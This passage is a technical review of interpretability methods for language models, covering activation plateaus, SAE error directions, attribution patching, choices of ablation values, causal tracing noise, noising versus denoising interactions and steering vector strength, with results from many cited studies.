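The new baselines also changed the interpretation of an earlier result about sparse autoencoders. An SAE's reconstruction of x usually differs from x by some distance ε, so replacing x with the reconstruction is a perturbation of size ε in the direction SAE(x) − x. In GPT-2, this replacement had produced a KL divergence roughly 2 to 4.5 times that of an isotropic random perturbation of the same size, and researchers called the reconstruction errors "pathological". When Lee and Heimersheim used covariance-matched directions, the baseline's KL divergence was generally closer to that of the reconstructions. The two were nearly equal at layer 6, but the match varied considerably at other layers. The reconstructions still changed the predictions as much as before, but at layer 6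 they had seemed abnormal mostly because they were compared with perturbations in directions to which the model is unusually insensitive.

The baseline also affects whether SAE feature directions look important. Lee and Heimersheim found that all the feature directions they tested had larger effects than isotropic directions, but only some had larger effects than the covariance-matched baseline. Features from sparser SAEs, which use fewer features per activation, had larger effects.

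A related test shows that a fairly long perturbation can have little effect. End-to-end SAEs are trained to preserve the model's predictions as well as, or instead of, its activations. Along their error directions, the KL curve stayed low until the perturbation reached a length of about 50, then rose sharply. Two natural activations at the same site are about 82 apart on average.

### Synthetic activations without plateaus

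If a plateau surrounds natural activations but not artificial ones, a sweep can show whether an artificial activation behaves like a natural one. Giglemiani and colleagues used this test on activations built from SAE features. In the simpler version, they replaced each feature active in a real activation with another that was active about equally often, at the same strength. In the more structured version, they also matched the angles between the strongest feature and the others.

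The structured activations did well as targets. When moving from one real activation toward another, the output changed fastest at an average perturbation length of 20.6, compared with 21.7 for structured targets, 24.8 for simple ones and 26.2 for covariance-matched random ones. Part of this advantage arose because the structured targets were closer to the starting point. When each sweep ran the whole way to its target, the fastest change came 56% of the way along for structured targets, 57% for simple ones and 52% for real ones. All these directions also included the negative of the starting activation, the component that Lee and Heimersheim criticized.

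The structured activations matched real ones less well as starting points. Giglemiani and colleagues perturbed each kind of activation towards random ones and recorded when the last-layer distance passed a fixed threshold. The distance grew most slowly around real activations and fastest around the simpler synthetic ones, while structured activations resembled random ones. A separate check suggested that SAE reconstruction error contributed little to this difference. Matching how common the features are, how strong they are and some of the angles between them was therefore not enough to reproduce the model's response to a natural activation.

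Finlayson and colleagues found a related difference in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, though their results don't fully match those for GPT-2. They rotated an activation through a full circle at constant norm, passed each point through several layers, and measured how fast the output moved per degree. Low speed means the layers compress differences, and high speed means they stretch them. Natural activations and covariance-matched synthetic ones both sat in low-speed basins, so low sensitivity at the starting point did not reliably identify a natural activation. The difference appeared on circles through two activations, where a high-speed barrier usually separated two natural activations, while two synthetic ones generally shared a basin. On 128 fresh pairs of natural activations, the height of this barrier distinguished natural from synthetic pairs with an area under the ROC curve of 0.938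 to 0.996, depending on the model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Natural and covariance-matched activations also differed in how their norms changed across layers. Natural activations' norms generally grew, while those of covariance-matched activations shrank at many layers. After further layers, the growth rate of the covariance-matched norms approached the natural rate. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as the model moving synthetic activations towards more natural states, although a normal growth rate doesn't show that the information in the activations has become normal.

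### Single directions against mixtures

Most of the earlier evidence for sensitive directions had disappeared once the directions no longer included −x, so a convincing test needed stronger controls. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, compared directions with mixtures of the same directions. They rotated an activation a towards a direction d by an angle α:

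a(α) = cos(α) a + sin(α) ‖a‖ d⊥/‖d⊥‖

Here d⊥ is the part of d orthogonal to a. The formula discards any part of d that lies along a, so subtracting a from the direction doesn't change the perturbation.

Their main experiments perturbed layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of 30 five-token web prompts. They measured the response as the median L2 change at the second-to-last layer over the prompts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this response exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the smaller of the two maximum responses, so that both directions would reach it. They had first tried one threshold for all directions, but sensitivities measured with KL divergence differed by a factor of up to about 70. The least responsive directions never reached the common threshold, and the most responsive ones crossed it at very small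 angles.

For a pair d₁ and d₂, made orthogonal to each other and to a, they then rotated towards the mixture cos(φ) d₁ + sin(φ) d₂. At φ = 0 this is purely d₁, at 90 degrees purely d₂, and at 45 degrees an even mixture. If α₁ and α₂ are the angles at which the single directions break the plateau, their model predicts the angle α(φ) for a mixture from

(sin α(φ) cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α(φ) sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

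This is the equation of a superellipse, with the exponent p estimated by the fit. At p = 2 the curve is an ordinary ellipse, and once each axis is scaled by its sensitivity, a mixture breaks the plateau at the same perturbation size as either direction alone. At p > 2 the curve bulges outwards, and a mixture needs a larger perturbation to break the plateau. As p approaches infinity, the curve approaches a square, and the plateau breaks only when the component along one of the two directions reaches that direction's threshold.

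The candidate feature directions included contrastive directions, which are differences between average activations on matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Others came from an SAE and from MELBO, a method that searches without labels for directions with a large downstream effect. The controls were isotropic random directions, the main axes of variation from PCA, and random differences. A random difference is the average of 30 differences between unrelated natural activations. It is the strictest control because it is constructed like a contrastive direction, except that the pairs don't share a concept.

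| Direction type | Mean p | 95% confidence interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| SAE features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

The contrastive result comes from 318 pairs drawn from 33 directions for meanings, natural languages and programming languages. It also held in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Yi, Aya, Mistral, Llama and Qwen families. The mean p for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across these models and across changes in layer, response measure, threshold, token position and source text. The evidence for MELBO directions is weaker because the lower end of their interval is barely above 2.

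The effect is consistent but small. If two directions break the plateau at the same angle, the formula gives a breaking angle for an even mixture whose sine is larger by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p). At p = 2.3 this factor is 1.046, so two directions that each break the plateau at 20 degrees would need about 21 degrees in combination. If the same formula held for an even mixture of 100 directions, the factor would be 1.35, but the experiments tested only pairs.

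Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true exponent p may be higher than they measured, because their directions only approximate the model's features. As they rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. In a two-layer toy network with known features, they found that p was 3 to 3.4 for the true feature directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. The toy network uses binary features and an unusual activation function, so these results are better evidence for the method than for any particular value of p in language models.

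### Error correction and simpler explanations

The theory behind these experiments starts from superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. The feature directions then can't all be orthogonal, so each active feature produces a small spurious signal along others. This interference would build up if every layer passed it on, so a network that computes in superposition has to suppress small deviations but let real features through. Such suppression would produce plateaus, and p > 2 is consistent with a mechanism that favours single features over mixtures.

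With an exponent of 2, the response would depend on a quadratic form, vᵀAv, where v is the perturbation and A is a matrix with at most as many nonzero eigenvalues as the activation has dimensions. Such a form can make the model more sensitive to some directions than to others, but it can't make the model more sensitive to every feature than to all mixtures of features when there are more features than dimensions.

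But superposition may not be necessary to explain plateaus. In a comment on Heimersheim and Mendel's post, one reader argued that their results would follow if the model behaves correctly and represents features as directions. A possible rationale is that a competent model should give nearly the same prediction after a slight change in context, so its output should be stable near natural activations. A step towards another natural activation changes features that matter to the prediction, while a random step moves only slightly along each of many directions. Heimersheim replied that the results still seemed to require some form of error correction, though not necessarily the kind that superposition theory predicts.

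This reply doesn't fully account for the 2026 results. Correct behaviour and linear features can explain why some directions matter more than others, but they don't obviously imply that a perturbation along a mixture of two important directions has to go further than one along either direction alone. Even so, p > 2 doesn't establish superposition, because a network with a separate dimension and threshold for each feature could also produce it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim themselves suggest that plateaus may reflect learned robustness, or a mechanism that returns activations to a lower-dimensional natural region without favouring particular feature directions. In preliminary searches, they also found directions with a high p that did not otherwise behave like features.

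### Null results at small sizes

Plateaus limit what a small perturbation can show, whatever their cause. If a 10-degree rotation leaves the output unchanged, the direction may be irrelevant, or the later layers may have cancelled the change. Extending the sweep can distinguish the two, as can applying an equally large perturbation in a direction known to matter at that site. If only the known direction changes the output, the null result is stronger evidence that the tested direction is irrelevant, but it is weak evidence if neither direction has an effect.

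A full patch from a very different prompt is usually a stronger test than a small nudge. In the interpolations by Janiak and colleagues, such a patch moved the activation across the boundary. A full patch at one site can still have no effect if the task depends on several sites, which may be what happened in the verb and translation tests by Shih and colleagues.

Plateaus can also protect an experiment. If a replacement value is slightly unnatural but stays on the same plateau, the later layers largely remove the error before it reaches the output. This helps when the error is a side effect of the method, but it also suppresses small changes that the experiment is meant to study.

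### Slopes and finite effects

Patching every component of a large model separately is expensive, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from gradients. Let M(a) be the output measure as a function of an activation a, and let δ be the change that the patch would make. Activation patching measures the effect directly, while attribution patching multiplies the slope at the starting point by the size of the change:

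true effect: Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimate: Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

An estimate based on the local slope is exact if the response is a straight line. On a plateau the slope is close to zero, so the estimate can miss a jump at larger perturbation sizes.

A linear estimate can greatly understate the effect of a large change in attention scores. Suppose an attention head divides its weight between two earlier tokens, and s is the first token's score minus the second's. The softmax gives the first token a weight of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). At s = −6, the weight and the slope are both about 0.0025. If a patch raises s to 6, the linear estimate is an increase of 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03, but the true increase is 0.995. *AtP* (2024) identifies this saturation as a source of false negatives, especially for the queries and keys from which the model computes attention scores. It proposes recomputing the attention weights exactly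 and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) estimates that the score must change by about log(1/w) before a small weight w becomes large, which is 4.6 for a weight of 1%. It adds that a learned direction can produce such a change when patching the whole activation doesn't.

Slopes can also overestimate an effect if the curve rises quickly and then levels off. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) examines one such outlier, in which the estimates matched the true patching effects only weakly (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large on average.

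Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor expansion to correct the estimate:

Δ ≈ ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. They judge reliability by the size of the second term relative to the first. In the attention example, the second term is about six times the first, a clear sign that the first term alone is unreliable. But adding the second term raises the estimate only from 0.03 to 0.21, because the curve changes shape so much between the two ends. Dividing the path into five steps and recalculating the slope and curvature at the start of each gives an estimate of 0.99.

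Tests on real models gave mixed results. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model has to choose the correct person after the researchers swap names in the prompt.

| Model and task | Slope only | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
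| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

In Pythia, a single correction overshot because the perturbation was too large for the approximation, as Zhang and Wang had predicted. For factual recall in Llama, even five steps removed less than a tenth of the error. Attribution patching had underestimated the effect of one attention head in GPT-2 by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th instead of 7th, and the correction moved it to 12th.

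Zhang and Wang also found that the error came mainly from the network after the patched component. The curvature of the whole downstream computation was 2 to 66 times that of the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. This fits the evidence that plateaus form over many layers, and it means a researcher can't judge the estimate from the patched component alone.

The reliability score is useful for choosing which components to check, but estimates it doesn't flag can still be wrong. For Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large. The score also depends on derivatives at the starting point. If a ReLU neuron is inactive there, the slope and curvature through it are both zero, so they can't be used to predict what happens once the perturbation activates it. The multi-step method works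 better on curves with late jumps because it takes measurements along the path, as a sweep does. When a conclusion depends on a particular component, actual patching avoids the approximation.

### Jumps at large sizes

A steep rise in the response curve at a large perturbation size shows that the later layers no longer cancel the perturbation, but the activation could have entered either another natural region or a state that no text produces. The output may also have changed because the text has become incoherent. Heimersheim and Mendel acknowledged that their plateau results might only show that GPT-2 is "weird if you go off distribution". A covariance-matched perturbation of the same length helps test whether the model responds this way to disruption in general. If it causes a similar jump, the jump can't be attributed to the chosen direction.

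Another useful check is whether the jump leads to the region where natural examples of the new behaviour lie. Finlayson and colleagues did this for refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Activations from compliant answers lay in one low-response basin along the refusal direction, and those from refusals lay in another. When they moved only the first response token's activation into the refusal basin, the model refused to answer "Why is the sky blue?" Activations at later tokens, which they didn't steer, also tended to lie in the refusal basin. This agrees with the basin account, but we would also expect those activations to lie there simply because a model that has begun to refuse tends to continue.

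Their language experiment tests more quantitatively whether steering works by moving activations between basins. If it does, the best perturbation size should land the activation at the point of lowest sensitivity in the target basin. They steered English text towards Chinese and used the response curve to choose the size separately for each token. On 10,000 web tokens from outside the tuning data, the model's most likely next token was Chinese 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% at the best fixed strength and 82.4% when they chose each strength by its result. The curve therefore helped predict which size would work, although the gain over a fixed strength was modest. Landing in a low-response basin doesn't show that the final state was natural, because covariance-matched synthetic activations also lay in such basins.

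## Choosing replacement values for patching and ablation

Patching and ablation have no separate strength setting like the one researchers can adjust in steering. The researcher replaces an activation h with a value r, and the choice of r fixes both the direction of the change and its size, ‖r − h‖. Two experiments that ablate the same attention head using different replacement values can therefore perturb the model by very different amounts and give different estimates of how much the head matters.

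### What a replacement removes and inserts

Much of the evidence on replacement values comes from the indirect object identification (IOI) task. GPT-2 small is given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" and should continue with "John", the name that has occurred only once. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Duplicate-token heads detect the repeated name. S-inhibition heads pass this information to the end of the prompt, where it steers the attention of the name mover heads away from the repeated name. The name mover heads then copy the other name to the output.

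Overwriting the output of a duplicate-token head deletes the information that Mary occurred twice. It may also insert new information, for example if the replacement comes from a sentence that repeats John. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this insertion "spoofing". Spoofing can make the model treat the sentence like a different one. It can also contradict the information from other heads, so that later activations take values that never occurred in training. Li and Janson argue that a measure of a component's importance should capture the deletion and as little spoofing as possible.

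### Zero, the mean and a resampled value

Zero is the simplest replacement because it requires no data, but it is an arbitrary activation value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) therefore repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with the mean activation as a check.

Replacing an activation with its mean over a dataset removes everything specific to the prompt but keeps whatever the prompts in the dataset share. A mean over IOI sentences keeps the information that the sentence involves two people, which a mean over general web text would mostly remove. A resampled value is the component's activation on another randomly chosen input. It also carries no information about the current prompt, but unlike most means, it occurred in a real run.

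The typical size of each change depends on the natural mean μ and on V, the variance of the activations summed over all coordinates.

| Replacement | Mean squared distance moved | Typical distance in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | V | about 28 |
| Resampled value | 2V | about 40 |
| Zero | V + ‖μ‖² | about 56 |

The last column uses measurements by Giglemiani and colleagues, who found a typical norm of 56 and a distance of 40 between natural activations in the residual stream at layer 1. Most ablations replace the output of one component rather than the whole stream, so these distances are only illustrative. But at any site, a resampled value moves the activation about √2 times as far as the mean does, because the original and the replacement both vary around the mean. Setting the activation to zero moves it furthest when the mean's norm is large compared with the natural variation.

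The mean thus gives the smallest mean squared change of any constant replacement, but it can still be an unnatural value. Suppose a component outputs (10, 0) when the answer is Mary and (0, 10) when it is John. The mean is (5, 5), which no sentence produces, and its length is 7.1 instead of 10. The mean is also shorter than typical activations when they lie near the surface of a sphere, because the average of points on a sphere lies inside it. With the GPT-2 figures above, the mean activation would have a length of about 48, compared with a typical length of 56.

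The choice of replacement value has a large effect when a researcher ablates most of a network at once, which is the usual way to test a circuit (a small set of components thought to perform a task). *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested circuits by replacing the contributions along all connections outside them. In models with at least 410 million parameters, setting 71–95% of the connections to zero reduced accuracy to less than 0.4%, which the paper attributes to activations leaving their natural region. With mean values, accuracy was 14–68% across the models.

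The paper also reports a result that depended on the replacement values. With resampled values, circuits extracted from one band of inputs did slightly better on that band, and the advantage was statistically significant in every model. With mean values, the advantage was not significant in any model, and it vanished with zeros. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations rather than from specialization. The zero-ablation test adds little support for the larger models, because zeros lowered their accuracy so much that an advantage could hardly have appeared.

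Some findings depend much less on the choice of replacement values. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts whose worked examples add one to every sum. After the researchers ablated a set of attention heads, the model always gave the ordinary sum and never the off-by-one answer, whether the replacement values were zeros, means or specific to each prompt. All three methods support the same conclusion about what these heads contribute, although accuracies of exactly 0% and 100% can hide smaller differences between the methods.

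### An optimised constant

Li and Janson propose replacing the component's output with whichever constant does the least damage. If M(x) is the model's normal prediction on input x, and M(x, a) is its prediction when the component's value is fixed at a, optimal ablation uses

a* = argminₐ E[loss(M(x, a), M(x))]

where the average runs over the inputs of the task. In practice they start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent.

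The best constant does no more damage than any other replacement that ignores the input. The expected damage from a random replacement is the average of the damage that each of its values would do as a constant, and this average can't be lower than the damage from the best constant. Li and Janson attribute all the extra damage from zeros, means and resampled values to spoofing, because these methods delete the same information as the best constant.

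They tested the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on IOI. For comparison, they also used matched prompts, which were the same sentences with different random names. The middle column shows each method's damage as a multiple of the optimised constant's, for the median component. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of components agreed with the ranking from matched prompts.

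| Replacement | Relative damage | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 | 0.590 |
| Resampled value | 5.6 | 0.828 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 0.825 |
| Matched prompt | 1.1 | 1 |
| Optimised constant | 1 | 0.907 |

Zero, resampled values and the mean rank in the same order by damage as they do by distance in the GPT-2 example. The optimised constant is an exception. It moves activations at least as far as the mean does, because the mean has the smallest mean squared distance of any constant, yet it does only a third of the damage. Much of the damage from mean ablation must therefore come from where the mean lies rather than how far it is from the original activation.

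Optimal ablation optimises only the output, so the replacement constant need not resemble any natural activation. It may reduce the damage by pushing later components into a state they never enter on ordinary text. The method measures how well the model could do without the component's information, which can differ from what the component contributes in a normal run.

The choice of replacement values also affects how good a circuit looks. Li and Janson tested IOI circuits with 1,000 connections by ablating the rest of the model. Optimised constants left a KL divergence 32% lower than matched prompts did, 62% lower than means and 88% lower than resampled values. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore evaluates a circuit together with its patching setting, which specifies what the researcher replaces and where the values come from.

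Li and Janson's best argument for optimal ablation uses the circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less error than the manual circuit. Under the other methods, even smaller circuits had 84–85% less error, which would mean that the careful manual study had missed most of what matters. This favours optimal ablation if the manual circuit is nearly right, as Li and Janson assume.

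### Gaussian noise in causal tracing

Researchers can also corrupt an activation by adding random noise. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, did this in causal tracing, a method for finding where a model recalls facts. They first ran GPT-2 XL on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved every activation. They then added noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle", and ran the prompt again, so that the model usually no longer predicted "Seattle". They repeated the noisy run while restoring one saved activation, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned.

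Meng and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings. Over 1,000 facts, it lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 at the last subject token recovered 8.7 percentage points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs across a run of neighbouring layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject at its last token.

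Suppose the embeddings have d coordinates, each with standard deviation σ. This noise then has a typical length of 3σ√d, while two random tokens are about √2·σ√d apart, so the noise moves an embedding about 2.1 times as far as replacing the token with a random one would. It also leaves the embedding about 3.2 times as far from the mean as a typical token. Such distances vary little in a space with this many dimensions, so hardly any real token would be that far out.

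The noise still doesn't delete the subject completely. In the same idealized case, the noisy embedding is 3σ√d from the original token and about 3.3σ√d from any other, so the original remains the closest match. This may help explain why weaker noise often fails. When Meng and colleagues used noise of one standard deviation, the answer's probability changed too little for tracing. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that the method is highly sensitive to the noise level, and that the model can recover the correct answer with slightly less noise. Noise strong enough to hide the subject therefore also produces embeddings unlike any the model receives from text.

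Meng and colleagues also tested other kinds of corruption. Uniform noise and noise with the natural mean and covariance of the embeddings both gave smaller effects that were still large enough to trace, and corrupting an extra token after the subject did not substantially change the results. These checks suggest that the results don't depend on a particular noise distribution, but they all involved adding noise to embeddings.

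### Replacing tokens instead of adding noise

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares corrupting a prompt with noise to symmetric token replacement, which replaces the key tokens with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". The replacement prompt has the same number of tokens and is as ordinary as the original, so every activation in the corrupted run is one the model produces on ordinary text.

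For factual recall, they built 145 pairs of prompts and restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at the last subject token of GPT-2 XL. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, as in the original study, but with token replacement the peak was barely noticeable. When they varied the number of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement. For some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, token replacement gave the sharper peak.

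They also repeated the search for the IOI circuit on 500 sentences, corrupting only the second occurrence of the repeated name. They restored one attention head at a time and counted it as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When effects were measured by the probability of the correct name, token replacement detected one of the three name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads. Noise detected no name movers and two S-inhibition heads, but it found a duplicate-token head that token replacement missed.

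Some of this disagreement comes from the outcome measure rather than from unnatural activations. Token replacement lowered the correct name's probability to 0.03 on average, which left little room for a harmful head to lower it further, while noise lowered it only to 0.13. When Zhang and Nanda used the logit difference, the two methods detected the same number of heads in four of the five classes.

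The attention patterns are better evidence that noise disrupts the computation. On normal sentences, the name movers gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. Token replacement preserved this pattern but swapped the two names, as expected, since it makes the other name the correct answer. With noise, the name movers split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. But a normally functioning model might also split its attention if it can't identify which name occurs twice, so the split alone doesn't show that the mechanism has broken down.

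The restoration test is harder to explain this way. The S-inhibition heads normally direct the name movers, so restoring their outputs should bring back the missing information. On a scale where 1 is full recovery, restoring them gave 1.04 after token replacement but only 0.49 after noise, where it also failed to restore the normal attention pattern. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise also reaches the name movers by other routes. They call the evidence tentative but recommend token replacement wherever suitable prompts exist.

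Li and Janson later repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL with an optimised constant in place of the subject's embeddings. Restoring attention layers 30–34 at the final token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with a peak of 20.2% when they used noise. Around the middle layers, recovery averaged only 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The constant therefore separated important layers from unimportant ones more sharply, but this separation may not be correct, and no real token produces these embeddings.

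### Noising and denoising

In patching, noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run, and need not involve random noise. Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. Both insert a natural value and change the component by the same distance, but they can give opposite results.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference between noising and denoising with a component C that combines two others, A and B. If C needs both inputs, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one does not restore it. If one input is enough, noising A has no effect because B still works, while denoising A restores the behaviour. In transformers, the first case resembles a head that depends on an earlier head, and the second resembles a head with a backup.

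The general reason is that a component's effect can depend on the state of the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, describe this with four runs. Let m and m′ be the component's values on the clean and corrupted prompts, and let b and b′ be the corresponding values of its bypass, meaning everything that reaches the same point in the residual stream without passing through the component. If Y is the output measure, then

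noising effect = Y(m, b) − Y(m′, b)

denoising effect = Y(m, b′) − Y(m′, b′)

The interaction is the noising effect minus the denoising effect. Causal-inference researchers call the noising effect the natural indirect effect and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect.

The simplest case is Y = m · b. The noising effect is then (m − m′)b and the denoising effect is (m − m′)b′, so

interaction = (m − m′)(b − b′)

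which is the product of the two changes. Suppose the clean prompt gives m = 3 and b = 5, and the corrupted prompt gives m′ = 1 and b′ = 1. Noising lowers the output from 15 to 5, an effect of 10. Denoising raises it from 1 to 3, an effect of 2. The interaction is 8, or 2 × 4. Both experiments changed the component by 2, but one found an effect five times as large as the other.

If all the values are 0 or 1, the product Y = mb describes the case where C needs both inputs, and the interaction is 1. When either input is enough, Y = m + b − mb and the interaction is −1. If the output is the sum of the two contributions, Y = m + b, the interaction is zero and both directions agree.

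For a general model, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · K

Here δ_M is the change in the component between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in its bypass, and K is the largest curvature of the downstream computation over the region between the four runs. The interaction is zero if either change is zero or if the downstream computation is linear in that region. In the example, K is 1 and the interaction equals the bound.

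The size of the patch is therefore only one of the two distances that matter, and choosing a closer prompt reduces both. If both changes in the example were half as large, with m′ = 1 and b′ = 1 as before, the denoising effect would fall by half, from 2 to 1, and the interaction would fall by three quarters, from 8 to 2.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also varied the patch alone for six IOI heads in GPT-2 small, moving each head's patched value from its clean activation towards its counterfactual one. The interaction grew almost in proportion to the distance moved. The product formula predicts this when the component's change varies and the bypass's change stays fixed. The interaction was positive for some heads and negative for others.

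### How interactions change the ranking of components

Researchers often use patching to rank components, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all attention heads by noising and by denoising, then compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical.

| Task and change of prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
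| IOI, the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| IOI, all names replaced and no name repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, all names replaced and no name repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |

The two versions of IOI in GPT-2 small provide the most informative comparison, because the model and the task are the same. The correlation falls from 0.919 to 0.509 when the prompts are further apart. Comparisons between tasks are less clear, since the tasks may also differ in how strongly their components depend on each other.

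With the more distant prompts, one name mover, head 9 in layer 9, had the largest denoising effect of all heads, 2.58 logits, but its noising effect was only 0.29, the 12th largest. One of the induction heads, which help to detect the repeated name, had the second-largest noising effect, 1.08, but a denoising effect of only 0.02. Restoring this head in a corrupted run has little effect because the heads that use its output still lack the other inputs they need.

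A negative interaction like the name mover's suggests that other components can do the same work, but it doesn't identify them. Four of the heads that researchers had labelled as backups behave like name movers, and all four had negative interactions. But when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the three main name movers, three of these four heads became no more important. Another backup head had an interaction close to zero, yet its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 after the same ablation.

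Finding such backups requires ablating heads together, which seems to make the choice of replacement value matter less. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well different methods recover the known IOI backup heads. Ablating one head at a time gave an area under the ROC curve from 0.603 with zeros to 0.753 with means. A method that accounts for other ablated heads scored 0.941 to 0.974, whether it used zeros, means, resampled values or random values matched to the natural mean and variance.

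These interactions may be hard to notice on simple benchmarks. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from programs, where the correct circuit is known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction in 99 of 129 such models, because each program variable has its own part of the residual stream. A method can therefore do well on these compiled models and still misrank components in a trained language model.

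### What a close counterfactual buys and costs

A prompt that differs from the original in only one respect usually changes the component and its bypass less, which limits the interaction. The replacement is also a natural value that fits most of the surrounding context. This is probably why matched prompts did so little damage in Li and Janson's comparison.

Patching between two prompts tests only the difference between them. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these can find components that distinguish the two people, but not those that detect a political leader or predict that a country comes next, since both prompts require those components.

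A low interaction doesn't show that an experiment has found the whole mechanism. In the IOI results, using closer prompts that swapped the names made noising and denoising agree, but it would also have left all four induction heads out of the top 26 in the noising ranking, including one that had ranked second with the more distant prompts. Both sentences in a swapped pair repeat a name, so the two runs share much of the computation that detects repetition. Replacing all the names removes the repetition and reveals these heads, but only through large interactions.

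Researchers can cover more of the mechanism by changing different parts of the prompt in separate experiments. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the name movers when they corrupted the second occurrence of the repeated name, but almost all their methods found all three when they instead corrupted the first occurrence and the other name. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring what each component does and a wide range of changes for checking a complete circuit.

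Li and Janson point out that many behaviours have no obvious matched prompt with the same sentence structure and number of tokens, and that constructing one requires judgement. A matched prompt also shares information with the original, so patching may leave in place information that helps the model answer. The choice of replacement may still have little effect on the main conclusion. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four ways of altering repeated sequences in the protein model ESM-3, and found that they affected the size of the circuit more than the mechanism identified.

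Checking a complete circuit usually means patching many components at once, and the effects of single patches may not predict their combined effect. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 26 heads in the IOI circuit with values from the more distant prompts, which lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped the model when the circuit was intact, but pushed it towards the wrong name when the circuit was ablated.

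## Choosing the strength of a steering vector

Steering replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α is a strength the researcher chooses freely. If α is too small, the model's behaviour stays the same, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. Researchers usually try several strengths and judge the text the model writes at each to find one between these limits.

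### What sets the total change

At a single site, the change has length |α|·‖v‖, and researchers set the length of v in different ways. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues scaled it to 1. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered models towards honesty or compassion, setting the length of v to the distance along v between the average activations for good and bad answers. At α = 1, steering towards honesty therefore moves the average activation for dishonest answers to the same position along v as the average for honest ones.

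Many experiments steer at several layers, and the additions build up because every layer writes to the same residual stream. For example, with α = 3 and vectors of length 10 at four consecutive layers, the sum of the additions has length 120 if the vectors all point the same way and 60 if they are orthogonal. The responses of the layers in between to earlier additions can also enlarge or shrink the total change.

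The size of the intervention also depends on which token positions are steered. Kelkar and colleagues steered every position, while Herbster and colleagues compared this with steering only the tokens the model generates. Steering the prompt affects the answer indirectly, because the model attends to the prompt's activations as it generates each token. A paper that reports only α therefore leaves out most of what a reader needs to work out the size of the intervention.

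### Sweeps and coherence thresholds

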